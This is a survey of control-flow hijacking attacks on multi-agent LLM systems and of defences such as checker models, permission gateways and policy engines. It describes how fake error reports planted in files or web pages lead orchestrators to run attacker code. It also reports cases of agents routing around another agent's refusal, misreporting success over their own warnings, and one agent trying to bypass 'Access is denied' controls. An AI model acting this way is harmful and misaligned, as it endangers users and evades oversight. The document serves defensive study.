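# Defences against control-flow hijacking in multi-agent LLM systems

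## What control-flow hijacking is and why multi-agent systems are open to it

Control-flow hijacking is an attack on systems in which several AI agents share a task. The attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, a file or a database record, and that text changes which agents run afterwards and what they do. The attacker needs no direct access to the system, and the victim is the ordinary user who gave it the task. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) named the attack in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. In laboratory tests, they used it to make three open-source agent frameworks run malicious code when the user had asked only to see a page or a file.

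Defenders have responded with checks by a second model, tighter permissions, plans that untrusted text cannot change, and labels that follow data from agent to agent. All of these defences have to contend with how a multi-agent system decides what to do next.

### Agents, tools and the orchestrator

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the program around it lets it call tools and feeds the results back, so that the model can choose each step based on the result of the last. A tool is any function outside the model, such as a web search, a database query, a command line or an email account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request, mediated by a model, that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. The definition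 is right to include reading for this subject, because the attack reaches the agent through something it reads.

A multi-agent system divides tools among several agents. For example, one browses the web, another opens files, and others write or run code. In most such systems, an agent called the orchestrator decides which other agent acts next and what instruction it gets. The agents it calls are its sub-agents. A task's control flow is which agents and tools are called, and in what order. A model chooses this path as the task runs, whereas in an ordinary program a programmer has written every possible path in advance.

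Magentic-One, a system from Microsoft Research, is a practical example of this (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). An orchestrator directs four sub-agents: one for the web, one for files, one that writes code and one that runs it. This division makes the orchestrator's choice easier, because it only picks a broad capability and leaves the individual clicks and commands to the sub-agent. The agent that runs code contains no language model that could refuse a request, so it executes what it receives.

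The orchestrator works in two loops. In the outer loop, it writes a task ledger, a working memory that lists the facts it has, the facts it must look up or derive, educated guesses, and a step-by-step plan in ordinary language. In the inner loop, it answers five questions at every step: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the team is making progress, which agent should go next, and what instruction that agent should receive. A counter goes up whenever the orchestrator finds a loop or a lack of progress. When the counter passes a threshold, set at two in the published experiments, the orchestrator leaves the inner loop, reflects on what may have gone wrong, rewrites the ledger and the plan, and starts again. Fourney and colleagues treat the plan as a hint, so the orchestrator and the sub-agents may depart from it.

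Triedman and colleagues tested three arrangements, of which this is the most elaborate:

- a fixed order ("round robin"), in which the agents take turns in a sequence that the developer sets at the start;
- a central orchestrator, which knows all the other agents and picks the next one at each step;
- a central orchestrator with a task ledger, as in Magentic-One.

In all three, each agent can see part of the history of what the others have thought and done.

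### Data and metadata

The agents pass each other two kinds of information, which Triedman and colleagues call data and metadata. Data is the content an agent returns, such as the text of a file, the figures from a table or a summary of a page. Metadata is the operational information around it, such as status reports, error messages and progress notes. If a user asks for last quarter's sales report, the report is data, and a message that the file is locked is metadata.

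An orchestrator that ignored metadata would be close to useless. Pages move, files turn out to be in the wrong format, and scripts crash because a library is missing. An orchestrator is meant to respond as a person would, by trying something else. In Magentic-One, the first three of the five questions collect status, and the last two use it to choose the next call. The stall counter exists only to make the system change course when the reports are bad.

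Sub-agents send data and metadata in the same form, as text in a message. Suppose a file contains text that looks like an error report: the file cannot be opened in the normal way, and another agent has to act on it first. The file-reading agent reads the file and passes this text to the orchestrator. The text now looks like metadata from a trusted agent, and it calls for the sort of correction the orchestrator is designed to make. The orchestrator assumes that a trusted agent's status reports originate with that agent, and nothing in the text shows that an outsider wrote this one.

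Triedman and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the same adaptivity and responsiveness to errors that make these systems good at honest tasks. A developer can remove the weakness by removing the adaptivity, but then the system fails when it meets an ordinary error such as a locked file. Much of the debate over defences is therefore about how much adaptivity a system can keep.

### A formal definition

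The 2025 paper gives the attack a formal definition. A multi-agent system is a directed graph, MAS = (A, C). The vertices A = {A₁, …, Aₙ} are the agents, and the edges C are the connections along which one agent can hand over to another. Write Aᵢ:α for agent Aᵢ taking action α, and Aᵢ:α(d) where the action involves an outside document d. A run of the system is then an action trace:

A₁:α → A₂:β → … → Aₙ:σ(d) → Aₙ:τ

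Each arrow is one step of the control-flow process, and the output of the action to its left helps to determine where it leads. An attack is a document d′ that the adversary has prepared so that the trace becomes

A₁:α → … → Aₙ:σ(d′) → attack trace

The user's request produces the same run as it would have without the attack until an agent reads d′, after which the adversary controls the run. The attack trace can be executable code or a plain-language goal that the agents work out how to reach.

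Under this definition, the attack does not affect the first part of the trace, so a check that runs only at the start of the task cannot detect it. The definition also does not require any agent to be compromised. In the paper's threat model, every agent is benign, and the adversary has no access to the prompts and can act only through content that the system reads.

Read strictly, the definition requires the diversion to last until the end of the run, so it excludes a planted text that adds one unwanted email and then lets the system finish the user's job. Later authors have been less strict. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls a case of this kind control-flow hijacking. The wider sense is more useful because it covers any attack in which untrusted content changes the control flow of a multi-agent system.

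### How it differs from jailbreaking and prompt injection

The victim of control-flow hijacking is a user who has done nothing wrong. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and writes a request designed to get past a model's safeguards and extract a harmful output.

Indirect prompt injection, a closer relative, uses instructions planted in content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that instruction instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

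Triedman and colleagues distinguish control-flow hijacking, which uses metadata to attack the layer that coordinates the agents, from indirect injection, which they describe as targeting a single agent's reasoning. They also distinguish hijacking from "prompt infection", in which planted instructions copy themselves from agent to agent and so corrupt many outputs.

The line between indirect prompt injection and control-flow hijacking is less sharp than their table of attack types suggests. Planted text that poses as an error report and directs the reader to a remedy still fits the ordinary definition of indirect injection, because it is an instruction in content that a model reads on someone else's behalf. Peters-Gill and colleagues accordingly treat hijacking as a possible result of indirect injection. It seems best to use "indirect prompt injection" for the way an attack gets in and "control-flow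 hijacking" for the damage it does to the system. The distinction is still useful because a model can resist every crude injected order and yet act on a plausible error report, which a defender who tests only for crude orders will miss.

### The confused deputy

The underlying failure has been known in computer security as the confused deputy problem since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory. To let it write this file, the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

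The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. The compiler could reject file names in the system directory, but some users may have a legitimate reason to write there. It could reject the name of the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from both its licence and the user who ran it, but no way to specify which it was using for a given write. He calls it a "confused deputy" because it acted with delegated authority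 without distinguishing the sources of that authority.

A hijacked agent system closely resembles the compiler case. The orchestrator trusts the sub-agent that reads the planted file, so when the sub-agent passes on the attacker's words, the orchestrator treats them as a trusted colleague's report. Triedman and colleagues describe the system as "laundering" the adversary's requests. The orchestrator then gives an order it is authorised to give, to an agent authorised to carry it out. Each permission check succeeds, as the operating system's check on the compiler did.

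Surapani and colleagues explain why this happens at tools. A tool is both a resource that permissions protect and a source of text from strangers. For example, an agent needs authority to open an email inbox, but anyone may have written the messages inside. They suggest keeping two maps of a system, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of content came from. The tool appears on both. In their reading, prompt injection bypasses authorisation because the agent acts on content from a tool with the original user's authority.

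Passing work from agent to agent creates another vulnerability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes it to the receiving agent, which treats a request as authorised because it came from an upstream agent. The paper also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission sets up another agent that has it, then delegates the forbidden action to that agent.

Hardy proposed fixing the compiler with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and grant permission to use it. The compiler would write the user's output with the user's token and its own statistics with its own token. This works because the compiler's code already handled the two files separately. A language model, by contrast, receives its instructions and untrusted text in one stream and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable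 deputy", and that designers should limit what a confused model can do because they cannot count on eliminating the confusion.

### The 2025 experiments

Triedman and colleagues ran their tests on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, and changed the default settings as little as they could. They used all three arrangements on AutoGen. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but used only the OpenAI models on Crew AI because the Gemini models did not work there.

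In the main test, a user asks the system to look at a web page. The page leads the system to fetch and run a file containing a short program that gives the attacker remote control of the machine. To keep the test safe and count successful attacks, the experimenters altered the agent that runs code so that it wrote a unique string to a log and stopped instead of executing the program. They tried three styles of fake error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each variant 10 times, for about 60 runs per pairing of orchestrator and model.

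They also measured three baselines. In the first, the user made the same kind of request but the file or page was harmless, and the systems succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. In the second, the user directly asked for the harmful action. The third used three indirect prompt injection templates from earlier research.

| Framework and orchestrator | Web attack, average | Web attack, range over models | Older injection templates | Direct request |
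|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, task ledger (Magentic-One) | 58% | 33–88% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, central orchestrator | 64% | 38–98% | no figure | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 58% | 60–100% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI, default | 53% | 43–62% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 45% | 2–90% | 0% | 50% |

The averages are the paper's own and call for some caution. In the fixed-order row, the average is lower than any single model's result, so it cannot be a correct plain mean of the four. In three of the other rows, the plain mean is higher than the printed figure. The gap between the web attack and the older templates is far too wide for these discrepancies to matter much.

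When a user directly asked GPT-4o to run a malicious program, it refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When a similar program came through a web page and a fake error, systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the framework. What the model had learned about harmful requests in safety training did not carry over to a request that looked like the next step in fixing an error.

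A system that runs its agents in a fixed order can still be hijacked, even though it has no orchestrator to mislead about who goes next. When the malicious files were already stored on the user's computer, attacks succeeded in 77% of attempts against the fixed-order system, compared with 67% against the system with the task ledger. A likely reason is that the developer fixes only the order of turns. Each agent still decides what to do with its turn after reading the shared history, and the agent that runs code gets a turn in every round.

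The form of the attack mattered more. When a single page held both the fake error and the malicious program, success on AutoGen dropped to around 20%. A screenshot of the page, with no machine-readable text, worked about a third of the time. On Crew AI the experimenters also tried to steal personal data. With GPT-4o in every role, that succeeded in 37% of attempts from a local file and 27% from the web. The remote-control program succeeded considerably more often, probably because the theft took more steps. Data theft still matters because many operators run agents in a sealed-off container, which does not protect the data that the agents need inside it.

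The transcripts show that malicious code can run even after an agent recognises the danger. In one Crew AI run, the orchestrator reasoned that executing the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It created a dummy file and practised on it, noticed that this was not the file the user had asked for, then went back to the real file and executed it. In an AutoGen run, the agent that writes code refused to produce anything malicious. The file-reading agent then wrote a malicious program, with a comment warning readers not to run it, and the next agent ran it. In several other Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the code to run. The split between data and metadata undermined safety in these runs because the warnings were in the data, as code comments, while the orchestrator acted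 only on the reported status.

Triedman and colleagues conclude that a lack of safety training in the individual agents is not the root cause. The transcripts support this conclusion, since the orchestrator treats one agent's refusal as another obstacle to work around.

Some of the paper's wider claims are too strong. Its near-zero results for indirect injection come from three older, general-purpose templates, whereas the hijacking texts were written for this kind of system. The comparison therefore does not show that indirect injection as a class fails against multi-agent systems. The experiments also tested no defences. No baseline gave a single agent all the tools, so it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from having several agents. This omission is common in the field, according to *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems.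 It found 21 evaluations in which a comparison with a single agent would have been informative, but only six included one.

OpenAI and Google have long since replaced all four models, so percentages such as 58% don't measure the risk of running a current system. The mechanism is still relevant, as is the question of whether newer models resist it in general or only in the forms they have already been exposed to.

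### What the tests of defences measure

Nearly every test of a defence reports an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but this measure is not standardised. Thirteen of the 44 evaluation papers that Yang and colleagues audited compute such a rate, and they differ in what they count as an attempt and what they count as success. One may count whole runs and another single messages or single agents, so a rate of 60% in one benchmark can describe a different event from 60% in another. A rate for the whole run also doesn't show how far an attack got. An attack that stopped at the first agent and one that was blocked after passing through four agents count as the same failure.

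The second number is utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the system still completes. Yang and colleagues want it reported separately from security. A system that declines every request has an attack success rate of zero, even though it completes no tasks.

The kind of attack used in testing also matters. A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that defence by someone who has learned how it works. Most benchmarks supply static attacks because they take little effort and are repeatable, but a real attacker who fails once will change the wording and try again. A low score on a static benchmark is therefore weak evidence of safety, and Peters-Gill and colleagues attach this warning to their own result of 0.0% for GPT-5.5 with no defence.

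### Where defences act

The most useful distinction among defences is whether a model or ordinary code makes the decision. An in-band defence relies on a model to judge or resist the text it reads. Examples include training a model to prioritise its instructions over anything it reads, marking untrusted passages so that they stand out, and asking a second model whether a message looks suspicious. An out-of-band defence is a rule that ordinary code enforces outside the model, such as a check that blocks any email to an address the user has not approved, regardless of the model's output.

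David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an attacker's data as an instruction. Parameterised queries fixed that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that neither can be mistaken for the other. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token. Detection, training and marking are attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. They can make an attack harder, and David C recommends some of them for that purpose, but he tells designers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards and to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

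Out-of-band defences still have drawbacks. They rely on code, which can enforce only the rules someone has written down, whereas a model can at least try to judge a situation nobody foresaw. Rules that are too strict also block legitimate work.

Yang and colleagues sort defences differently, by the object that each one controls, and arrive at four "control primitives".

Identity, policy and authority enforcement controls who may take part, what each participant may do, and how much authority an agent passes on when it delegates. This directly addresses the confused deputy problem. It depends on every handover going through the check, and on the check still having the information it needs about origin and purpose.

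Control of trust and interaction structure changes which agents can influence which others, by rearranging the connections between agents or giving less weight to unreliable ones. The survey relates it mainly to groups in which some agents are malicious. It helps less when every agent is honest and the malicious content comes from a web page, although having fewer connections still leaves fewer routes for that content to spread.

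Detection, attribution and containment covers monitors that check messages or behaviour for signs of an attack, then block a message or isolate an agent. A monitor that checks each message in isolation may miss a hijacking, because each step is a reasonable request from one agent to another.

Governance of state, provenance and information flow controls which information may pass from one agent to another and keeps a record of its origin attached to it. In the example of the fake error report, this record would in principle tell the agents what they didn't know, that a stranger wrote the report. The guarantees are strongest where all traffic passes through the mechanism, and they weaken wherever a model rewrites the text or information travels through a side channel that the mechanism doesn't cover.

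Real defences often combine several of these. For instance, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the planning model is meant to provide control-flow integrity (execution that stays within a plan fixed by trusted input alone). It uses both authority control and information flow to do this.

Yang and colleagues add two cautions. First, blocking one step of an attack does not prevent the harm if another route leads to it, as in the AutoGen run where one agent refused and another wrote the program instead. Second, stopping an attack does not undo it. By the time a monitor isolates the compromised agent, the planted text may already be in shared memory, in a file that another agent will open later, or in the instructions of an agent that the compromised one started. The survey found much less work on cleaning up after an attack than on preventing or containing it.

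## Asking a model whether a step serves the user's task

A developer can add a checking model to a working multi-agent system without rebuilding it. The checker reads what the agents are doing and judges whether it still serves the user's task. It can use the user's request as a reliable reference because the attacker did not write it. This is still an in-band defence, so its effectiveness is limited by how well the checker interprets what it reads.

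### LlamaFirewall

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes a set of open-source guardrails that Meta runs in production. One scans agent-written code for insecure patterns. The other two, PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck, look for signs that someone has taken over an agent.

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scores the raw text of user messages and tool outputs. The system drops any text that scores above a threshold the developer sets. The classifier targets explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, which tend to reuse the same phrases and formatting tricks. Its predecessor also targeted subtler changes of goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it assessed text without reference to the user's request. With the narrower aim, the share of attacks detected on an English test set rose from 21.2% to 97.5%, at a setting that flags 1% of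 harmless prompts.

AlignmentCheck is a large general-purpose model that runs each time the agent chooses an action. Its input is the user's request, a record of the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the latest action. It returns a short observation, a line of reasoning, and a true-or-false verdict on whether the agent is pursuing an unintended goal. If the verdict is "true", the system halts the agent.

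Chennabasappa and colleagues withhold tool outputs from the checker, so text planted in those outputs cannot reach it directly. They also instruct the checker to give the agent the benefit of the doubt and pass actions that are related to the user's request, even if they do not directly advance it.

They tested both checks on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 realistic tasks paired with planted instructions. AlignmentCheck used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model.

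| Checks in use | Attack success rate | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

The five-point drop in utility means the two checks together stopped about one in ten of the tasks the agents would otherwise have completed.

These figures come from replayed transcripts of ten models, all attacked with the same template. The experimenters counted an attack as prevented if either check flagged it at any point. A replay cannot show what an agent would do after a check intervened. The agent might recover and finish the task, or it might reach the attacker's goal by another route.

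### Task Shield

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, apply their test to instructions as well as actions. A model extracts every instruction from every message, including any buried in tool outputs. The user's own instructions form a list of tasks, T. For every other instruction e, the model gives a score s(e, t) for how far e contributes to each task t, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (directly). The shield then adds up the scores:

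S(e) = Σ s(e, t), over all t in T

It treats e as misaligned only if S(e) = 0. A misaligned tool call does not run, and the agent receives a warning and a reminder of the user's tasks so that it can try again. A tool output that contains a misaligned instruction still reaches the agent, but with a warning attached.

AlignmentCheck looks for an action that is clearly unrelated to the user's goal, and it never sees the tool output that prompted the action. Task Shield instead requires a step to contribute to a task, and it applies this test to the tool output before the agent acts on it. It also places the burden of proof on the instruction, because its scoring prompt instructs the model to give zero to any intermediate step that it cannot justify as necessary.

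Jia and colleagues also used AgentDojo, but with live agents and one trial per task. With GPT-4o as both agent and checker, the shield cut the success rate of the strongest of three attack styles from 47.69% to 2.07%. The share of tasks completed during attacks rose from 50.08% to 69.79%, probably because the planted instructions no longer diverted the agent. The main drawback was slower runs. With GPT-4o-mini on the benchmark's workplace-messaging tasks, the median run took 63 seconds with the shield and 6 seconds without it.

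### The argument for a model's check

Both designs depend on the same three premises:

1. A hijacked step looks different from a helpful one.
2. The checker sees enough context to tell them apart.
3. The text that the checker reads does not sway its verdict.

If all three hold, the checker stops hijacks and allows legitimate steps. The planted instructions in AgentDojo fit this argument well because they typically ask for an unrelated task, such as sending a link to a colleague while summarising a web page.

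An ordinary error report is harder to judge. Suppose a user asks for a summary of last quarter's sales, and the file-reading agent reports that another agent must convert the spreadsheet before anyone can open it. The conversion wasn't planned, but the spreadsheet may really be in an old format. Or an attacker may have written the report so that the "conversion" runs a program the attacker chose.

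### Telling a hijack from a repair

In this example, the same step can be either a repair or a hijack. Converting the file is related to the summary, so it passes AlignmentCheck. It also makes a later, necessary step possible, so Task Shield should score it above zero. Both verdicts are right only if the report is true.

Models seem to find instructions harder to reject when they look relevant to the task. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) gave agents command-line tasks. They moved a necessary piece of information from each user's request into a file or a command's output, next to a harmless instruction that the task did not need. The MiniMax-M2.7 model ignored the unneeded instruction 88% of the time when it was unrelated to the task, but only 50% of the time when it was closely related. The study tested agents rather than checkers, but Task Shield normally uses the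 agent's own model as its checker, so it may well have the same weakness.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) directly examines checkers for agents that operate a computer. The misaligned actions that were hardest to detect had no clear signal, such as a malicious instruction or an obviously harmful result. Most of them only wasted effort, so missing them did little harm. A hijack disguised as a repair would have equally few signals and could do far more damage.

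A step can also serve the task even though the user would not permit it, so asking whether it helps is a poor test of permission. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that records the sound in a kitchen. The recording might reveal useful ingredients, but a request for recipes does not authorise it. Mavali and colleagues recount a real case from OpenAI, involving no attacker or fake report, in which a coding agent met an "Access is denied" error during a legitimate task and tried to get around the security controls.

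### What the checker can see

AlignmentCheck does not receive tool outputs, so it has to infer from the agent's behaviour why a step happened. In one published trace, a user asks an agent to visit two colleagues' websites and send them feedback. After fetching the first site, the agent goes to a third site that the user never mentioned. AlignmentCheck flags this as misaligned because neither the request nor the trace refers to that address.

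The verdict was correct in that run, but the trace would have looked much the same if the first website had moved and left a genuine notice of its new address. The checker cannot read the page, which contains the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

Task Shield does read the page, and it labels each instruction with the tool that returned it. But the label omits who wrote the text, which is the most important fact. In the spreadsheet example, the genuine report and the planted one would both be labelled as coming from the file-reading tool.

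### Keeping the checker from being swayed

Extra context given to the checker may contain the attacker's words. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can target the checker as well as the agent, so they withhold tool outputs from it and recommend scanning its input with PromptGuard. Jia and colleagues instead let their checker read tool outputs, with a warning to treat them cautiously. They concede that extraction or scoring may fail if the checking model is weak or an adversary probes it.

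Withholding tool outputs from the checker is also likely to protect less in a multi-agent system. AlignmentCheck reads only messages that an agent has written, which keeps most outside text away from it when there is a single agent. If there are several, a sub-agent may restate a planted error report in its own words, and AlignmentCheck would then read the report as an agent's message. Neither team tested this, since AgentDojo uses single agents with tools.

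Agents often state their motives, which Chennabasappa and colleagues give as another reason to expect AlignmentCheck to work. An agent might write that it is transferring money because a website told it to, and a checker can easily catch that. But an agent that believes a fake error report will write that it needs to convert the file first, which makes the hijack look more legitimate.

### Why a stricter checker blocks useful recovery

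Making the checker stricter works only if it can distinguish hijacks from repairs at least slightly. Suppose it cannot, and it blocks a certain kind of step with probability p. It then blocks a share p of both the hijacks and the repairs that take that form, so raising p to prevent more attacks also prevents more recoveries.

When Jia and colleagues were designing Task Shield, they first asked the model to judge each step as aligned or not aligned, and it sometimes rejected legitimate preparatory steps. For example, checking whether a meeting room is free does not book the room, but an agent has to do it first. They introduced graded scores so that a step with any value could pass.

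Weak checkers have the same difficulty. In Chennabasappa and colleagues' tests, small Llama models blocked attacks effectively but also stopped a lot of legitimate work. In one published example, an agent filling a shopping cart found that its product searches returned nothing, then followed a planted instruction to list saved apartments. The larger models flagged the apartment listing. The smallest model also declared the agent compromised, but its explanation was about the product search, which it took for a failed query and treated as evidence of an attack, even though such errors are ordinary.

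The benchmark from Mavali and colleagues measures this drawback directly, because an agent can finish its task only by acting on something it finds along the way. They tested six defences against prompt injection. With GPT-5.4 mini, SIC, which rewrites tool outputs to remove instructions, cut the rate at which agents followed an instruction the task did not need from 65% to 3%. It also cut task completion from 36% to 1%, because it removed necessary information too. Task Shield did much better with the same model, cutting the rate of following unneeded instructions to 7% while keeping task completion at 33%. The improvement did not carry over to MiniMax-M2.7 or Qwen-3.6, and Mavali and colleagues conclude that Task Shield's success depends on the model doing the judging.

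Better design can reduce both kinds of error when there is a real difference between aligned and misaligned steps. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, studied mistakes made without an attacker, such as sending money when the user wanted to request it. A model without a structured method misjudged 44.3% of misaligned runs on one benchmark and 32.4% on another. On the second benchmark, it also intervened in 31.2% of runs that had completed their task. A checker that looked in turn for evidence supporting the choice of tool, the values passed to it and the interpretation of the request reduced the misjudged runs to 2.1% and 18.7%, and the unneeded interventions to 13.0%.

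The improvement might not extend to hijacking, because the checker accepts evidence from the history of the run, which includes tool outputs. A planted error report would therefore supply the evidence the checker looks for.

### Evidence from multi-agent pipelines

Two studies from 2026 tested models' judgment in multi-agent systems. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a four-agent pipeline with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. A Supervisor made of ordinary code passes each task to a Researcher, then to a Validator that approves or refuses it, and finally to an Executor. They ran a test set of 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks three times.

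They wanted to know when an attack had defeated the reviewer, even if something else later stopped the action. For this they defined the Judgment Bypass Rate:

JBR = N_b / N_a

Here N_a is the number of attacked trials with an unsafe task, and N_b is the number of those in which the attack skipped or displaced the Validator's genuine review.

The rate was 100% when the attack poisoned the agents' shared memory. The experimenters simulated this attack by replacing the Validator with a routine that forged approvals without calling a model, which guaranteed the 100% rate. The result is therefore not evidence that a model's judgment is easy to fool.

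In the other attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the Validator read the resulting summary. The Validator never approved an unsafe task, but it refused between 49% and 59% of the legitimate tasks because the forged approval made it treat them as suspicious. That would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt work.

Safin and colleagues then added an Observer, an extra model call that removes forged claims of approval before the Validator sees them. Wrongful refusals fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the Judgment Bypass Rate rose to 4.2% of unsafe tasks. They suggest that the Validator had been refusing tasks because of the suspicious text, and that without it the Validator had to judge the tasks themselves and sometimes erred. The forged approvals were conspicuous, so subtler text could well produce more bypasses, and the study tested only one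 model, Gemma 4.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested the simpler in-band defence of writing each agent's limits into its standing instructions. Their six agents processed financial documents, with one assigned to check the others' output against regulations. Four of the six still acted outside their role in at least one test. Instructions planted in tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, and instructions passed between agents succeeded in 31%.

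These rates lean towards the worst case. Paul and Nandy tested three models, all now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), and reported the highest rate for each attack. They also kept revising attack texts that failed in early rounds.

They then put a filter at every agent's boundary, which checked the format and length of messages and used a small classifier to look for instructions. The filter alone reduced the success rate of instructions planted in tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%. The success rate of instructions passed between agents stayed at 31%, although the filter covered those messages too, possibly because agents normally give each other orders and a planted one does not stand out.

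### One layer among several

Developers of these checks do not generally offer them as a complete defence. Chennabasappa and colleagues call LlamaFirewall a "final layer of defense" and describe AlignmentCheck as experimental. They argue that stricter methods rely on policies written in advance, which transfer poorly between deployments. On this view, a checker that misses some attacks is still worth having, as long as another layer catches them.

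Attackers who tailor their methods to a defence usually get past it, and a review that Paul and Nandy cite puts their success rate above 85% against leading defences. The value of layering therefore depends on whether the layers miss different attacks. By a rough estimate from the LlamaFirewall figures, PromptGuard missed 43% of the attacks that succeeded with no defence, and AlignmentCheck missed 16%. If their misses were unrelated, about 7% of these attacks would get past both. About 10% did, so their misses overlap somewhat, even against a single fixed template.

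A fake error report is likely to make the overlap worse. It need not contain any of the override phrases that PromptGuard looks for, so only AlignmentCheck is left to stop it, and the step it requests is related to the user's task. Asking a third model the same question about the same text would probably add little, but a different kind of layer can add more. In the pipeline that Safin and colleagues built, a permission check written in ordinary code blocked the few unsafe tasks that got past the Validator.

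## Limiting what each agent may do

Permission checks written in ordinary code are an out-of-band defence, so persuasive text does not change their result. They usually aim to enforce least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the permissions its job needs.

Removing unneeded permissions does not stop control-flow hijacking by itself. In the 2025 experiments, the agent that ran the attacker's program needed permission to run programs to do its job. A useful policy therefore has to control which tools an agent has, when it may use them, and with what arguments.

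### Why least privilege is hard to apply to agents

A programmer can list in advance the files that an ordinary program will open. An agent picks its plan during the task, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that different plans for the same task can need different resources. Surapani and colleagues warn that this tempts developers to hand over a wide range of tools at the start. They define least privilege at five levels:

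- which tools the agent can see;
- whether the current step needs the tool it has picked;
- which arguments it may use, such as a recipient, a file path or an amount;
- how much of the tool's output goes back to the model;
- how much authority a sub-agent receives.

Paul and Nandy tested a control at the first level. In their six-agent system, the retrieval agent could query documents but not run code, and the code agent could run calculations but not open the compliance databases. A gateway outside the models enforced these limits and stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. But attacks using instructions passed between agents still succeeded 31% of the time, the same as before, and the success rate of attacks using instructions planted in tool outputs fell from 43% to 34%. This is probably because an attacker can still do harm with the tools an agent is allowed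 to use, or by corrupting what it reports to the others.

A check must also cover every route to a tool. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents over the internet, more than 40% of which exposed tools without authentication. A strict policy around one agent does not stop callers from reaching such a server by another route.

### One request through a policy check

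*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks every tool call, including the call's arguments, against a security policy, an explicit set of rules on which calls are allowed.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

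A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, states whether it allows or forbids calls to that tool, sets conditions on the arguments, and gives a fallback for blocked calls. Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a pattern of text. By the time the agent has read the planted message, the policy contains four rules, all of which allow something:

| Tool | Calls allowed |
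|---|---|
| Search emails | Only for Alice's address and the subject line the user gave |
| Look up Slack details | Yes (the tool takes no arguments) |
| Read emails | Only the 20 most recent |
| Send a Slack message | Only to the user's own account |

The planted instruction works on the agent, which proposes a call to the email-sending tool with the stranger's address and the contents of the inbox. Progent then takes these steps:

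1. It collects the rules that name the email-sending tool.
2. It puts any "forbid" rules ahead of "allow" rules, so that a prohibition wins if the two conflict.
3. It inserts the call's actual arguments into each rule's conditions and applies the first rule whose conditions hold.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

None of the four rules names the email-sending tool, so Progent blocks the call at the last step. By default, the agent receives an error message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's task. The agent then posts the summary, which Progent allows because the recipient matches the fourth rule. Progent makes both decisions without using a model.

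### How Progent writes and updates its policy

At the start of this task, nobody knows that the agent will need Slack. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside text. This policy allows only the search for Alice's email.

After each tool call in Progent, a model decides without seeing the tool's output whether the policy may need to change. If so, the model reads the output and drafts a new policy. Reading the output exposes the model to any planted text, so Progent passes the draft to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied.

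Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), so that it allows nothing the old one did not. Otherwise it is an expansion. Narrowings take effect automatically, and expansions need approval. Between approvals, the policies form a shrinking sequence:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

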